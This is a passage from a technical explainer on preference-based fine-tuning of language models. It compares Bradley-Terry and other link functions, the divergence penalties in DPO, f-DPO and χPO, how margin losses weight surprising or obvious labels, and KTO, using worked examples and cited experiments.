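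The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit the earlier case, where 75% of annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. Allowing any strictly increasing link does not fix this. The score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, which are both positive, so the model must predict that more than 75% of annotators prefer A to C.

Wills and colleagues measure this kind of failure with a quantity from graph theory called the curl. For three answers, they add the log-odds that A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each log-odds is the difference between two answers' scores, so the scores cancel and the sum is zero. The triangle-curl is the average of the squared sum over random triples of answers. They prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

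The table shows the results for three sets of preferences, assuming each pair is compared equally often. The last column shows how far the average log loss per label is above the lowest a model could reach by fitting each pair separately.

| Preferences | A over B | B over C | A over C | Curl | Best Bradley-Terry fit | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 75% | 75% | 90% | 0 | 75%, 75%, 90% | 0 |
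| Ordered | 75% | 75% | 75% | 1.10 | 68%, 68%, 82% | 0.013 |
| Circular | 75% | 75% | 25% | 3.30 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.131 |

In the ordered case, the model correctly predicts which option the majority prefers in every pair, but gets the size of the majority wrong. In the circular case, it learns nothing, even though the labels are far from random.

For a sufficiently large network, the extra loss of the best model is at most about 1/24 of the triangle-curl. Wills and colleagues also prove that this extra loss is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl when all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. At δ = 0.1 the two bounds differ by a factor of 25, so the triangle-curl gives only a rough estimate of the extra loss. Wills and colleagues leave a method for estimating the triangle-curl from real labels to future work.

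A non-zero curl does not show which part of the Bradley-Terry model has failed. Gaussian annotators with preferences of 75%, 75% and 91% can be described by one score per answer, yet their log-odds have a curl of −0.13 because log-odds use the wrong link. Using the Gaussian link's margins instead brings the curl to zero. No change of link does this for the ordered preferences in the table, because their curl under any link is the margin that link assigns to 75%, which is always positive.

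When no score fits, the result also depends on which pairs the annotators compared. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the log loss weights each pair's Kullback-Leibler divergence by how often the pair appears in the data. In the earlier example of ordered preferences, if nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts a 90% preference for A over C. If the same annotators instead never compare A with B, the model predicts an even split between A and B.

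### What a wrong link still recovers

A wrong link affects the direction of each preference least, since a model that can fit every pair freely still identifies which option the majority prefers. Wills and colleagues add a standard bound for models that don't reach the lowest possible log loss. Such a model's accuracy in predicting labels is below the best possible accuracy by at most the square root of twice its extra log loss. An extra loss of 0.013 thus allows a shortfall of up to 16 percentage points, although there is no shortfall in the ordered example.

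A positive margin means only that training moved the model in the right direction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the model can still assign a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the preferred one if the reference model favoured the rejected answer strongly enough.

The signs of the comparisons alone also leave much of the model undetermined. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability and β = 1. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best model produces the top answer 67% of the time. With rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2, every comparison has the same sign as before, but the best model produces the top answer 49% of the time.

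Kallus examines how much one can learn from signs when the noise may differ from pair to pair, as long as annotators favour the better answer more often than not. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy and brevity, choosing the weights that predict the most labels correctly recovers their relative sizes. But the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times under the usual square-root rate. For rewards as flexible as a language model's, Kallus considers recovery doubtful because many different rewards share the same signs. The result for weighted sums also does not automatically carry over to DPO, which uses the log loss as a smooth substitute for counting correct signs.

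Kallus also simulated what happens when the assumed link is wrong. The simulated annotators followed the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions by s, which at s = 0 is the Bradley-Terry model. At s = 1.5, annotators pick the better answer only 56% of the time when the reward gap is 1, but 94% of the time when it is 2. With ten possible answers, 1,000 labelled pairs and every model held to the same divergence from the reference, DPO did well at s = 0 but earned less reward as s grew. A method that estimated the link during training performed best at every s.

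A small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave results in the same direction, though it had only four repetitions and the methods that estimated the link were less stable there. Because a reward model stood in for the annotators, the experiment tests what happens when the link is wrong, but doesn't show how far real annotators depart from the logistic link.

### The annotator as a probability distribution

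Dumoulin and colleagues suggest a different way to think about the annotator. They suppose that each annotator carries an implicit distribution p\* over answers, roughly the answers that this person would like to see and how often. The annotator then picks A over B with probability

p\*(A) / (p\*(A) + p\*(B)),

a rule named after the psychologist Duncan Luce. This is the Bradley-Terry model with reward log p\*(y). Fitting a reward model to such choices therefore estimates a probability distribution, and Dumoulin and colleagues prove that with unlimited data e^r is proportional to p\*.

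DPO does not reproduce this distribution. For an annotator who follows Luce's rule, its best model is proportional to π_ref(y) · p\*(y)^(1/β). Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the annotator's distribution favours A by 4 to 1. At β = 1, the trained model also favours A by 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, it favours A by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to give answers in the proportions that annotators favour, even though the model predicts their choices perfectly.

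The same labels could also come from annotators who judge how much more probable an answer is under p\* than under the reference model, with β scaling the comparison exactly as in DPO. In that case, the best DPO model equals p\*. Choice data cannot distinguish between the two accounts because they can predict identical labels. The accounts differ in what they assume the annotators wanted, and so in whether the trained model copies p\* faithfully or exaggerates it.

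Luce's rule also tends to favor short texts, because a longer text is usually less probable as a whole. Dumoulin and colleagues built a synthetic annotator from a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under Luce's rule, it preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 tokens 97% of the time, although the model would almost never generate a short sentence itself. When they kept the logistic link but replaced each text's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, the figure fell to 5%.

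## What does the divergence from the reference model assume?

A developer can also keep DPO's model of the annotator and change the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, proposed f-DPO, which allows a family of penalties. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proposed χPO, which adds a chi-squared term to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. Both methods keep the Bradley-Terry model and the log loss. (f-PO, despite its name, changes the fitting divergence instead.) The penalty determines how far the model moves for a given reward, so it makes no assumption about how annotators choose, but it does make assumptions about the reference model and the data.

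### From a penalty to a loss

Let t = π(y)/π_ref(y) be an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. An f-divergence is the reference model's average of some convex function of t. This function is the f in f-DPO. It has nothing to do with the margin loss f(u), so call it h, with h(1) = 0. The objective becomes

average reward − β × Σ π_ref(y) h(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

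Setting h(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the usual penalty. Setting h(t) = −log t gives the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. The marginal gain r(y) − βh′(t) must therefore be the same number λ for every answer, which gives

r(y) = βh′(t) + λ.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so λ cancels, and the loss on one pair is

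−log σ( βh′(t⁺) − βh′(t⁻) ).

For reverse KL, h′(t) = log t + 1, which gives DPO. Other penalties replace the logarithm with their own h′. The cancellation matters in practice because λ usually has no explicit formula. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) computes the best model directly in small simulations, which requires finding λ numerically.

The derivation fails if the best model gives some answer a probability of zero, because that answer's reward could then be anything below a certain level. Wang and colleagues therefore require h′ to be undefined at t = 0. In the cases they use, h′ falls to minus infinity there, so the best model never drops an answer completely. The chi-squared penalty, h(t) = (t − 1)²/2, does not meet this condition. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives the best model under this penalty as t = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β), which removes every answer with a reward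 below λ. χPO prevents this by adding the KL term t log t, which makes h′(t) = t + log t. Huang and colleagues prove that their guarantees stay the same if the KL term has a much smaller weight, as long as it is positive.

### The same choices can produce different models

Suppose β = 1 and annotators prefer A to B 88% of the time, which means a reward gap of 2 under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose also that training leaves B's probability unchanged, and let t be the ratio of A's probability after training to its probability under the reference model. The KL penalty requires log t = 2, so A becomes about 7.4 times as probable. χPO requires t + log t = 3, so A becomes only about 2.2 times as probable, even though both trained models fit the annotators' preference rate exactly.

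Some penalties cannot produce this gap while B's ratio is 1. Under forward KL, h′(t) = −1/t, which is −1 at t = 1 and always negative. If B's ratio stays at 1, the gap stays below 1 however probable A becomes, so B has to become less probable. The last column of the table accounts for this by giving the trained model's probability of A when A and B are the only answers and the reference model gives each 50%.

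| Penalty | h′(t), up to a constant | A's ratio if B's is 1 | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log t | 7.4 | 88% |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2t/(1+t)) | none | 95% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | −2/√t | none | 84% |
| Forward KL | −1/t | none | 81% |
| Mixed chi-squared (χPO) | t + log t | 2.2 | 74% |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of the two models with their average. The α-divergences, whose slope is (1 − t^(−α))/α, range from reverse KL as α approaches 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

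The rows differ partly because the penalties differ in strength. Close to the reference model, χPO's penalty is twice as strong as the KL penalty at the same β, and the Jensen-Shannon penalty is half as strong. With β = 2, the KL penalty would give A a ratio of 2.7, close to χPO's 2.2. The penalty's shape matters more when the reward gap is large. At a gap of 10, the KL penalty with β = 2 gives a ratio of 148, while χPO with β = 1 gives 8.8.

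### Why a new penalty can look like a new link

Huang and colleagues use the term "link function" for t + log t, which connects a probability ratio to a reward. The annotator model has a separate link function, which connects a difference in reward to the probability of a choice. In χPO, that function is still σ.

The two are easy to confuse if you look only at log-ratios. In the example, the log-ratios of A and B differ by 0.79 under χPO. This difference corresponds to a 69% preference under DPO with β = 1, but an 88% preference under χPO. On a plot of choice probability against log-ratio difference, χPO therefore seems to assume less noisy annotators than DPO does.

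A true link, however, depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If both ratios fall by a factor of ten, the log-ratios still differ by 0.79, but χPO's predicted preference drops to 71%. The Bradley-Terry rule that odds multiply still holds, because χPO gives each answer a single score.

Preference labels can thus reveal a wrong link but not a wrong penalty, because a flexible enough model can reproduce the same rewards, and so fit the labels equally well, under any penalty that f-DPO allows. Huang and colleagues similarly note that if DPO and χPO start from the same set of possible reward functions, they fit the same reward and then turn it into different models. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also considers a Bradley-Terry reward fit with a chi-squared term in the penalty.

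An f-divergence can also be the training objective itself. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, fix a target distribution and train a model to approximate it. If the model can match the target exactly, every divergence leads to the same result, whereas in f-DPO changing the divergence changes the target. Go and colleagues tried four divergences on thirteen tasks and found that none was always best, though Jensen-Shannon often gave a good balance.

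### Coverage of the data

The chi-squared penalty reflects how far a developer can trust the fitted reward. Labels make the reward accurate, on average, for answers that the reference model writes. The trained model's average error is the reference model's average of t times the error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√(average of t²) × √(average squared error),

with both averages taken over the reference model's answers. The average of t² is exactly 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, so the penalty limits how much the error can grow.

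The KL divergence is a poor guide to this growth. Consider a model that always gives an answer that the reference model gives only once in 1,000 times. The average of t² is 1,000, so the reward error could be about 32 times its typical size. The chi-squared divergence is about 500, but the KL divergence is only 6.9.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with four possible answers. In one version, the reference model gives a decent answer (reward 0.5) 50% of the time, a worthless one (reward 0) 40% of the time, and two rare answers 5% of the time each. One rare answer is excellent (reward 1) and the other is worthless. If the labelled pairs include neither rare answer, the fitted reward may swap their values. At β = 0.1, DPO's best model then gives the worthless rare answer 94% of the time, compared with 26% for χPO's. Doubling DPO's β, which matches the two penalties near the reference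 model, lowers DPO's figure only to 53%.

They also prove a general guarantee for χPO, in which the number of labels needed to do about as well as another model depends on how well the data cover that model's answers. For DPO, the number depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered model that training could produce. *SquareχPO* (2025) attributes the difference to pessimism, which here means distrusting high rewards where data are scarce.

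The guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the labelled pairs. In OLMo 3's pairs, two other models wrote them, so distance from the reference model may not show how well the data cover an answer. The guarantee also assumes that the annotator's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer the same kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

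They tested χPO by training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline, and the table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
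| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO degrades much less with long training and a weak penalty. Its penalty is stronger than DPO's at the same β, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because after four passes DPO with β = 0.05 still did worse than χPO with β = 0.005. These results come from one small model on one task, though, and neither method's best result clearly beats the other's.

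### Diversity

Reverse KL averages over the trained model's own answers, so it penalises the model only slightly for no longer giving some of the reference model's answers. Forward KL penalises dropping any of them, because it averages over the reference model's answers.

Wang and colleagues compared divergences on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. Reverse KL gave the highest alignment accuracy, 67.2%, but the least varied answers, with only 15% of two-word sequences being distinct. Jensen-Shannon had 66.8% accuracy and 16% distinct sequences, and forward KL had 54.3% and 21%. The α-divergences fell in between, with accuracies from 57.4% to 61.7%.

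Forward KL makes the same assumptions about the annotator as DPO, so they cannot explain its low accuracy. A likelier cause is that −1/t hardly changes once an answer's ratio is high, so further increases during training barely affect the loss. Accuracy was also an imperfect guide to quality. GPT-4 judged the Jensen-Shannon model's answers to the open-ended questions of MT-Bench to be better than the reverse KL model's.

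The same trade-off appears when a program, rather than annotators, checks the answers. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), training with reverse KL led to a single style of solution, while forward KL preserved several. On unfamiliar types of problem, the reverse KL models could still solve only about 85% of those they had solved before. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL did better than forward KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, probably because forward KL kept the answers too random. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a KL penalty preserves useful diversity when the starting model is capable but can hinder learning when that model is weak.

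The KL penalty rewards randomness and also favours answers with high probability under the reference model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives these two effects separate weights, a and b. The reward becomes a log π(y) − b log π_ref(y) plus a constant, and the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same. A developer can then encourage more varied answers without also placing more trust in the reference model.

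### Only the logarithm is both separable and proper

f-DPO and χPO fall outside the general framework of Zhou and colleagues. That framework requires the penalty to come from a proper loss over all possible answers, which charges a cost for whichever answer occurs. Zhou and colleagues justify this by pointing out that training happens in rounds, so the model from one round should be the best reference for the next.

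A loss is separable if its value for an answer depends only on the probability the model gave to that answer. Separable losses are convenient for language models because nobody can list all possible answers. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the only separable proper loss is the log loss, up to a scale factor and constants.

The proof is short if the costs are smooth. Let ℓ_y be the cost function for answer y and p_y its true probability. The average cost can be lowest at the true probabilities only if the product p_y ℓ_y′(p_y) is the same for every answer. If we hold A's probability fixed and move some probability from B to C, the product for A does not change, so the product for B cannot change either. The product is therefore constant, and each ℓ_y is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. With only two answers, fixing A's probability also fixes B's, so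 the argument does not apply and other losses, such as squared error, can be proper.

The separable squared cost (1 − q)², where q is the predicted probability, fails with as few as three answers. If the true probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, the average cost is lowest at predictions of 67%, 33% and 0%.

A separable penalty in this framework makes the reward a difference, g(π(y)) − g(π_ref(y)) for some function g, whereas f-DPO makes the reward a function of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Only the logarithm turns a ratio into a difference, so reverse KL is the only f-DPO penalty that fits the framework. Zhou and colleagues leave the other penalties as an open problem.

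f-DPO still fits the labels with the log loss on two outcomes, which is proper. The f-divergences used here also satisfy the stated reason for the requirement, since each is zero when the model equals its reference and positive otherwise. But they don't have the form of an average loss per answer, so the theorem shows a limit of the framework more than a fault in f-DPO.

Zhou and colleagues also show how to replace KL within the framework. The loss can penalize the probabilities of all the other answers too, in a form where the terms that can't be computed cancel when two answers are compared. With logarithmic penalties, each answer's score becomes its log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the answer's probability. They identify this as the design of ORPO, a 2024 method that needs no reference model. For a long answer, q is so close to zero that the log-odds are almost identical to log q,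 so using log-odds matters only if a method first rescales the probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens.

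## How does a loss treat labels it finds very surprising or very obvious?

The penalty for leaving the reference model determines how a reward turns into probabilities, while the margin loss f(u) determines how strongly each label affects training. Losses differ most when u is far from zero, in the regions statisticians call the tails. When u is large and positive, the label is obvious because the model already ranks the two answers the same way. When u is large and negative, the label is surprising because the model strongly favors the other answer.

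The table gives the gradient weight, the size of f′(u), in both tails and at the start of training.

| Loss | u = −4 | u = 0 | u = 4 | As the margin falls further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log (DPO) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | levels off at 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 0 | stays at 1 |
| Squared (IPO) | 10 | 2 | 6, pulling back | grows without limit |
| Truncated quadratic | 10 | 2 | 0 | grows without limit |
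| Exponential | 55 | 1 | 0.02 | grows without limit |
| Probit | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.0001 | grows without limit |
| Savage | 0.035 | 0.25 | 0.0006 | falls to zero |

Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its whole row, so only the pattern within a row matters. The implied link fixes one part of that pattern, the ratio of the weight at −u to the weight at u. Rearranging the link's formula shows that this ratio equals P/(1 − P), where P is the preference probability the link assigns to a margin u. A Bradley-Terry annotator has odds of 55 to 1 at a margin of 4, and the log and Savage losses both have this ratio between their outer columns. But the link doesn't fix how large the two weights are compared with the weight at zero, so two losses can assume the same annotator and still treat a surprising label very differently.

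### When every label agrees

The log loss has a negative slope everywhere, so a label always raises the margin, though by less as the margin grows. Suppose a model trains on one pair alone, every label favours A, and each step raises the margin by the gradient weight. The margin is then about 2.3 after 10 steps, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. At β = 0.1, a margin of 6.9 means the two log-ratios differ by 69. Optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge steps when gradients are small, can make the margin grow faster.

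The main objection Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raised to DPO was that unanimous labels override the KL penalty. They tested this with three possible answers, a uniform reference model and three labels: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved essentially all the probability to A at every strength of regularisation they tried.

On the same three labels, the squared loss instead has a target of 1 for every margin. The margins can't all be 1, because the margin of A over C is the sum of the other two. The loss is lowest when those two are 2/3 each and the margin of A over C is 4/3. At that minimum, the model gives A a probability of 45% when IPO's parameter τ is 1 and 96% when τ is 0.1, so the developer can still control how far the model moves.

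DPO has the reverse problem with answers that appear in the data only as losers. It pushes their probability towards zero, again whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this case more common, because a small dataset drawn from a huge range of possible answers will contain many that never win. Losing one comparison is weak evidence that an answer is bad, and they argue that the model should stay close to the reference when it has so little evidence.

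They also suggest why older RLHF suffered less from this. Unanimous labels imply an infinite reward there too, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) penalised large weights in the reward model and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this safeguard unless the developer stops training early or finds a substitute.

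The objection is still current, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) repeats it in presenting a training method based on IPO.

### The tail as a hidden regulariser

Tang and colleagues explain how a loss on pairs can restrain a model at all, given that it contains no explicit penalty. Near the reference model, where margins are small, a smooth loss is approximately

f(0) + f′(0)u + ½f″(0)u².

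The linear term rewards agreement with the label because f′(0) is negative. The quadratic term penalises a large margin in either direction, which keeps the model near its reference.

This hidden penalty resembles the KL penalty but applies to different answers. Tang and colleagues show that the KL divergence and a squared penalty on log-ratio differences have the same gradient if the answers come from the model being trained. The loss on pairs applies its penalty to answers in the dataset. In their small example with overlapping bell curves, the dataset penalty has several local minima, some far from the reference model. Reducing the hidden penalty can therefore leave the KL divergence unchanged or raise it.

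At larger margins the approximation fails, and the effect of each loss depends on how it treats labels the model already agrees with. Under the log, exponential and Savage losses, the push towards a larger margin weakens but never reverses. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop pushing at a margin of 1, and the squared loss pushes the margin back down beyond that point. Tang and colleagues conclude that losses which stop or push back regularise more strongly at the same β.

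Their experiments on summarising text partly support this. At large β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the KL divergence lowest, followed by the hinge loss, while the log, exponential and Savage losses let it rise the most. Relative to its slope, the exponential loss's quadratic term at zero is as strong as the squared loss's, so its higher divergence suggests that the tail is the cause. At small β, where a developer would most want a safeguard, the losses hardly differed.

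Tang and colleagues also think unanimous labels are less of a problem in practice, since people rarely agree completely. But a pair with only one label is unanimous by default, so only shared parameters and early stopping limit its margin. Long training removes the second limit, which may partly explain why DPO got worse over repeated passes through the data in the χPO experiments.

### When a label contradicts the model

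A label with a margin of −4 may be a mistake, or it may be correct and the model wrong. The influence function, from robust statistics, measures how strongly such labels affect training if they are mistakes. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that training finds. The influence function is the derivative of θ(ε) at ε = 0, which is how fast the parameters start to change as flipped labels are introduced.

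Its form follows from the condition for a minimum. With clean data, the average gradient at θ(0) is zero. Adding a few flipped labels disturbs this balance, and the parameters shift until the curvature of the clean loss compensates. To first order, the shift per unit of contamination is

−H⁻¹ × (average gradient of the flipped labels),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss. Each flipped label's gradient is f′(u) times the gradient of its margin. If the gradient of the margin stays bounded, the contradicting tail of f decides how much influence an extreme label can have.

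An influence function is bounded if it stays below a finite limit however strongly the label contradicts the model. It is redescending if it falls back to zero as the contradiction grows, so the most extreme labels have no effect. Boundedness is the weaker property, because many labels with limited influence can still change the fit substantially.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies this test to five methods. Its Theorem 3 classifies DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO as bounded but not redescending, and IPO as unbounded. Conservative and robust DPO correct for an assumed rate of wrong labels, which changes the limit of the weight but does not bring it to zero. At an assumed rate of 10%, the weight on increasingly surprising labels levels off at 0.9 for conservative DPO and about 1.13 for robust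 DPO, compared with 1 for DPO.

The IPO result is correct for the loss in the IPO paper, (difference of log-ratios − 1/(2τ))², whose slope grows in proportion to how strongly the label contradicts the model. The table in Fujisawa and colleagues gives a different formula, which puts the difference of log-ratios inside a logistic function. That version would be redescending, because the logistic function flattens out.

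Their entry for Dr. DPO is harder to accept. This method minimises −β′ log(average of p^(1/β′)), where p is the model's probability for the label and β′ is a setting. Differentiating gives each label a weight proportional to p^(1/β′)(1 − p), multiplied by a factor that depends on the whole dataset and is the same for every label. This weight approaches zero as p does, so Dr. DPO should be redescending under the formula as printed.

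Fujisawa and colleagues also present their own method, Hölder-DPO, as the first alignment method with a proof that it is redescending. Their claim that no existing method is redescending is too broad, because Tang and colleagues had already included the Savage loss. Its weight falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.035 at −4 and then towards zero, so by the influence formula above it is redescending under the same condition on the model's gradients.

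### Why redescending helps only when pairs share parameters

The log and Savage losses are both proper, and both imply the Bradley-Terry link. If each pair had its own freely adjustable margin, both losses would be minimized when p equals the observed share of labels, including wrong ones. The Savage loss gives surprising labels less weight than the log loss does, but in that case it also reduces the weight of obvious labels on the same pair by the same proportion.

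The difference appears when pairs share parameters. Suppose the model has one adjustable number θ, with a true value of 1. Half of the comparisons are hard, with a margin of θ, and half are easy, with a margin of 6θ. The annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, but 5% of their labels are then flipped at random. This lowers the share of labels for the better answer on easy pairs from 99.8% to 94.8%. With unlimited labels, DPO settles at θ = 0.53, because fitting the errors on easy pairs, which should have had almost none, requires a lower θ. The Savage loss settles at θ = 0.85, because it gives the easy pairs little weight and relies more on the hard ones, where a 5% flip rate changes the proportions less.

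Random flips hurt the squared loss less in this example than its unbounded influence would suggest, shrinking its best θ by only 10%, from 0.174 to 0.156. The loss pulls large positive margins back down, which keeps the easy pairs at a margin near 1, so a flipped label on one of them has a margin near −1 instead of −6. An unbounded weight matters only if margins become large, so the squared loss remains vulnerable when a model reaches large margins anyway, for example on answers that resemble many others in the training data.

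Redescending losses also have a drawback, because they give a very surprising label little weight whether the label or the model is wrong. If the model has become confidently wrong about a pair, with a margin of −4, a correct label gets twice the weight it would get at a margin of zero under DPO, but only a seventh of its zero-margin weight under the Savage loss. Training starts from a margin of zero, so the model has no such errors at first, but it can acquire them if early batches are unrepresentative or if answers that look alike differ in quality.

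### How often annotators get obvious comparisons wrong

When a loss is the negative logarithm of a link, the weight it gives a contradicting label at −m is the rate at which the logarithm of the annotator's error probability falls as the gap m grows. For large m, a Bradley-Terry annotator's error probability falls roughly as e^(−m), so the weight is near 1. A Gaussian annotator's error probability falls much faster, roughly as e^(−m²/2), so the weight grows with m. A contradicting label should therefore count more as evidence against the model when large errors are assumed to be rarer.

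People also make mistakes unrelated to the size of the gap, such as pressing the wrong button, misreading the instructions or losing attention. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in 2017, six years before DPO, when they trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games from human judgments. Contractors compared video clips lasting one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average. The reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula but added a 10% chance that the person answers at random. They reasoned that people err at a constant rate, which does not fall to zero when the difference in reward is extreme.

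A random answer is right half of the time, so the link becomes

0.05 + 0.9σ(u),

which never falls below 5% or rises above 95%. The corresponding loss has almost the same weight as DPO at u = 4, but at u = −4 its weight is 0.24 instead of 0.98. The weight peaks at 0.63, near a margin of −1.5, and then falls to zero. A loss from 2017 was thus already redescending, at least when written as a function of the margin. In the example with hard and easy pairs, it recovers θ = 1 exactly, since a 10% rate of random answers is the same as a 5% rate of flips.

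This rule does not solve the problem of unanimous labels. The probability 0.05 + 0.9σ(u) rises towards 95% without reaching it, so any pair on which more than 95% of labels agree still has no finite best margin. A loss can protect against mistaken labels without preventing margins from growing without limit, or the reverse, because the two protections depend on different tails of the loss.

The 10% figure has little support. Christiano and colleagues removed several components of their system one at a time to see which mattered, but not this rule. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they don't say how they chose the number, and estimates the rate from data instead.

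Later researchers used constant errors mainly to simulate annotators. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, draws a choice from a Bradley-Terry model and then flips it with a fixed probability. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) gives each simulated user an accidental error rate between 0 and 20%, in addition to ordinary noise, and chooses its settings so that most users' total error rates are between 15% and 40%. It cites an earlier study in which people's error rates ranged from 12% to 37%. We can't infer the constant error rate from such totals, because most of the errors could come from close comparisons.

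### Links with heavy tails

A link can also make the error probability fall slowly toward zero as the gap grows. Student-t distributions are bell curves with heavier tails than the Gaussian, and how heavy depends on the degrees of freedom, ν. If the noise in a comparison follows a Student-t distribution, the error probability at a large gap m falls in proportion to m^(−ν), and a contradicting label's weight falls roughly as ν/m. The Cauchy distribution is the case ν = 1, and the Gaussian is the limit as ν grows. Aslam, Gilani and colleagues (2012) describe a paired comparison model built on the Cauchy distribution, so the idea predates preference training for language models.

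The table shows how often each annotator picks the worse answer, with every link rescaled to have DPO's slope at zero.

| Noise in the comparison | Gap 2 | Gap 4 | Gap 8 | Weight of a contradicting label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10.5% | 0.6% | under 0.0001% | grows without limit |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0.03% | levels off |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 13.3% | 3.6% | 0.6% | falls slowly to zero |
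| Cauchy | 18.0% | 9.8% | 5.0% | falls slowly to zero |
| Logistic, 10% random answers | 13.8% | 6.0% | 5.0% | falls quickly to zero |

Ordinary comparison data seldom show which row is right. The statistician Hal Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) raises this problem in its title, where "linear" means that the choice probability depends on a difference of scores. Hamilton and colleagues cite it and one other paper for the close match between Bradley-Terry and Gaussian fits. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which describes software for behavioural research, also reports nearly identical estimates from the two models and prefers Bradley-Terry partly because it is easier to compute. Stern had also defined a wider family of models, based on comparing gamma-distributed random variables. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics'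 *Paired comparison model*, this family contains both models as special cases.

However, these findings concern links with thin tails, and they reflect the comparisons that people usually collect. Most of these comparisons fall in the middle of the curve, where all the links are similar. Christiano and colleagues selected clips on which their reward models disagreed, which would tend to leave out the obvious pairs that could have tested their 10% rule.

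Deliberately collecting obvious pairs would be much more informative. In 200 judgments at a gap of 8, a Bradley-Terry annotator would almost certainly make no mistakes, while a Cauchy annotator would make about ten. This test could easily reject the Bradley-Terry model, but it could not distinguish the Cauchy annotator from one with a constant error rate, since both are wrong 5% of the time at that gap. Distinguishing them would require even easier pairs, on which the Cauchy annotator's error rate continues to fall.

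### KTO's saturating value function

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived a loss with two flat tails differently. Their method needs no pairs, only single answers that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

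Let r be the answer's log-ratio and z₀ the reference point, an estimate of how far the model has moved from its reference overall. With default settings, the loss on a desirable answer is

1 − σ(β(r − z₀)),

and for an undesirable answer the sign inside σ is reversed. Write v for the quantity inside σ, so that v is positive when the model agrees with the mark. The loss is then 1 − σ(v) and its gradient weight is σ(v)σ(−v). This weight is 0.25 at v = 0 and 0.018 at both −4 and 4, so training nearly ignores an answer whether its mark is very surprising or very obvious.

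Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's effect on the parameters vanishes as its label becomes either very surprising or very obvious to the model, provided the gradient of the answer's log-probability stays bounded. They see this as a possible advantage, because an answer marked desirable that the model scores very low may be mislabelled. They also acknowledge the risk that training will ignore examples that are difficult but correct. To reduce that risk, they suggest more passes through the data and a lower β, which widens the range of examples that still affect the parameters.

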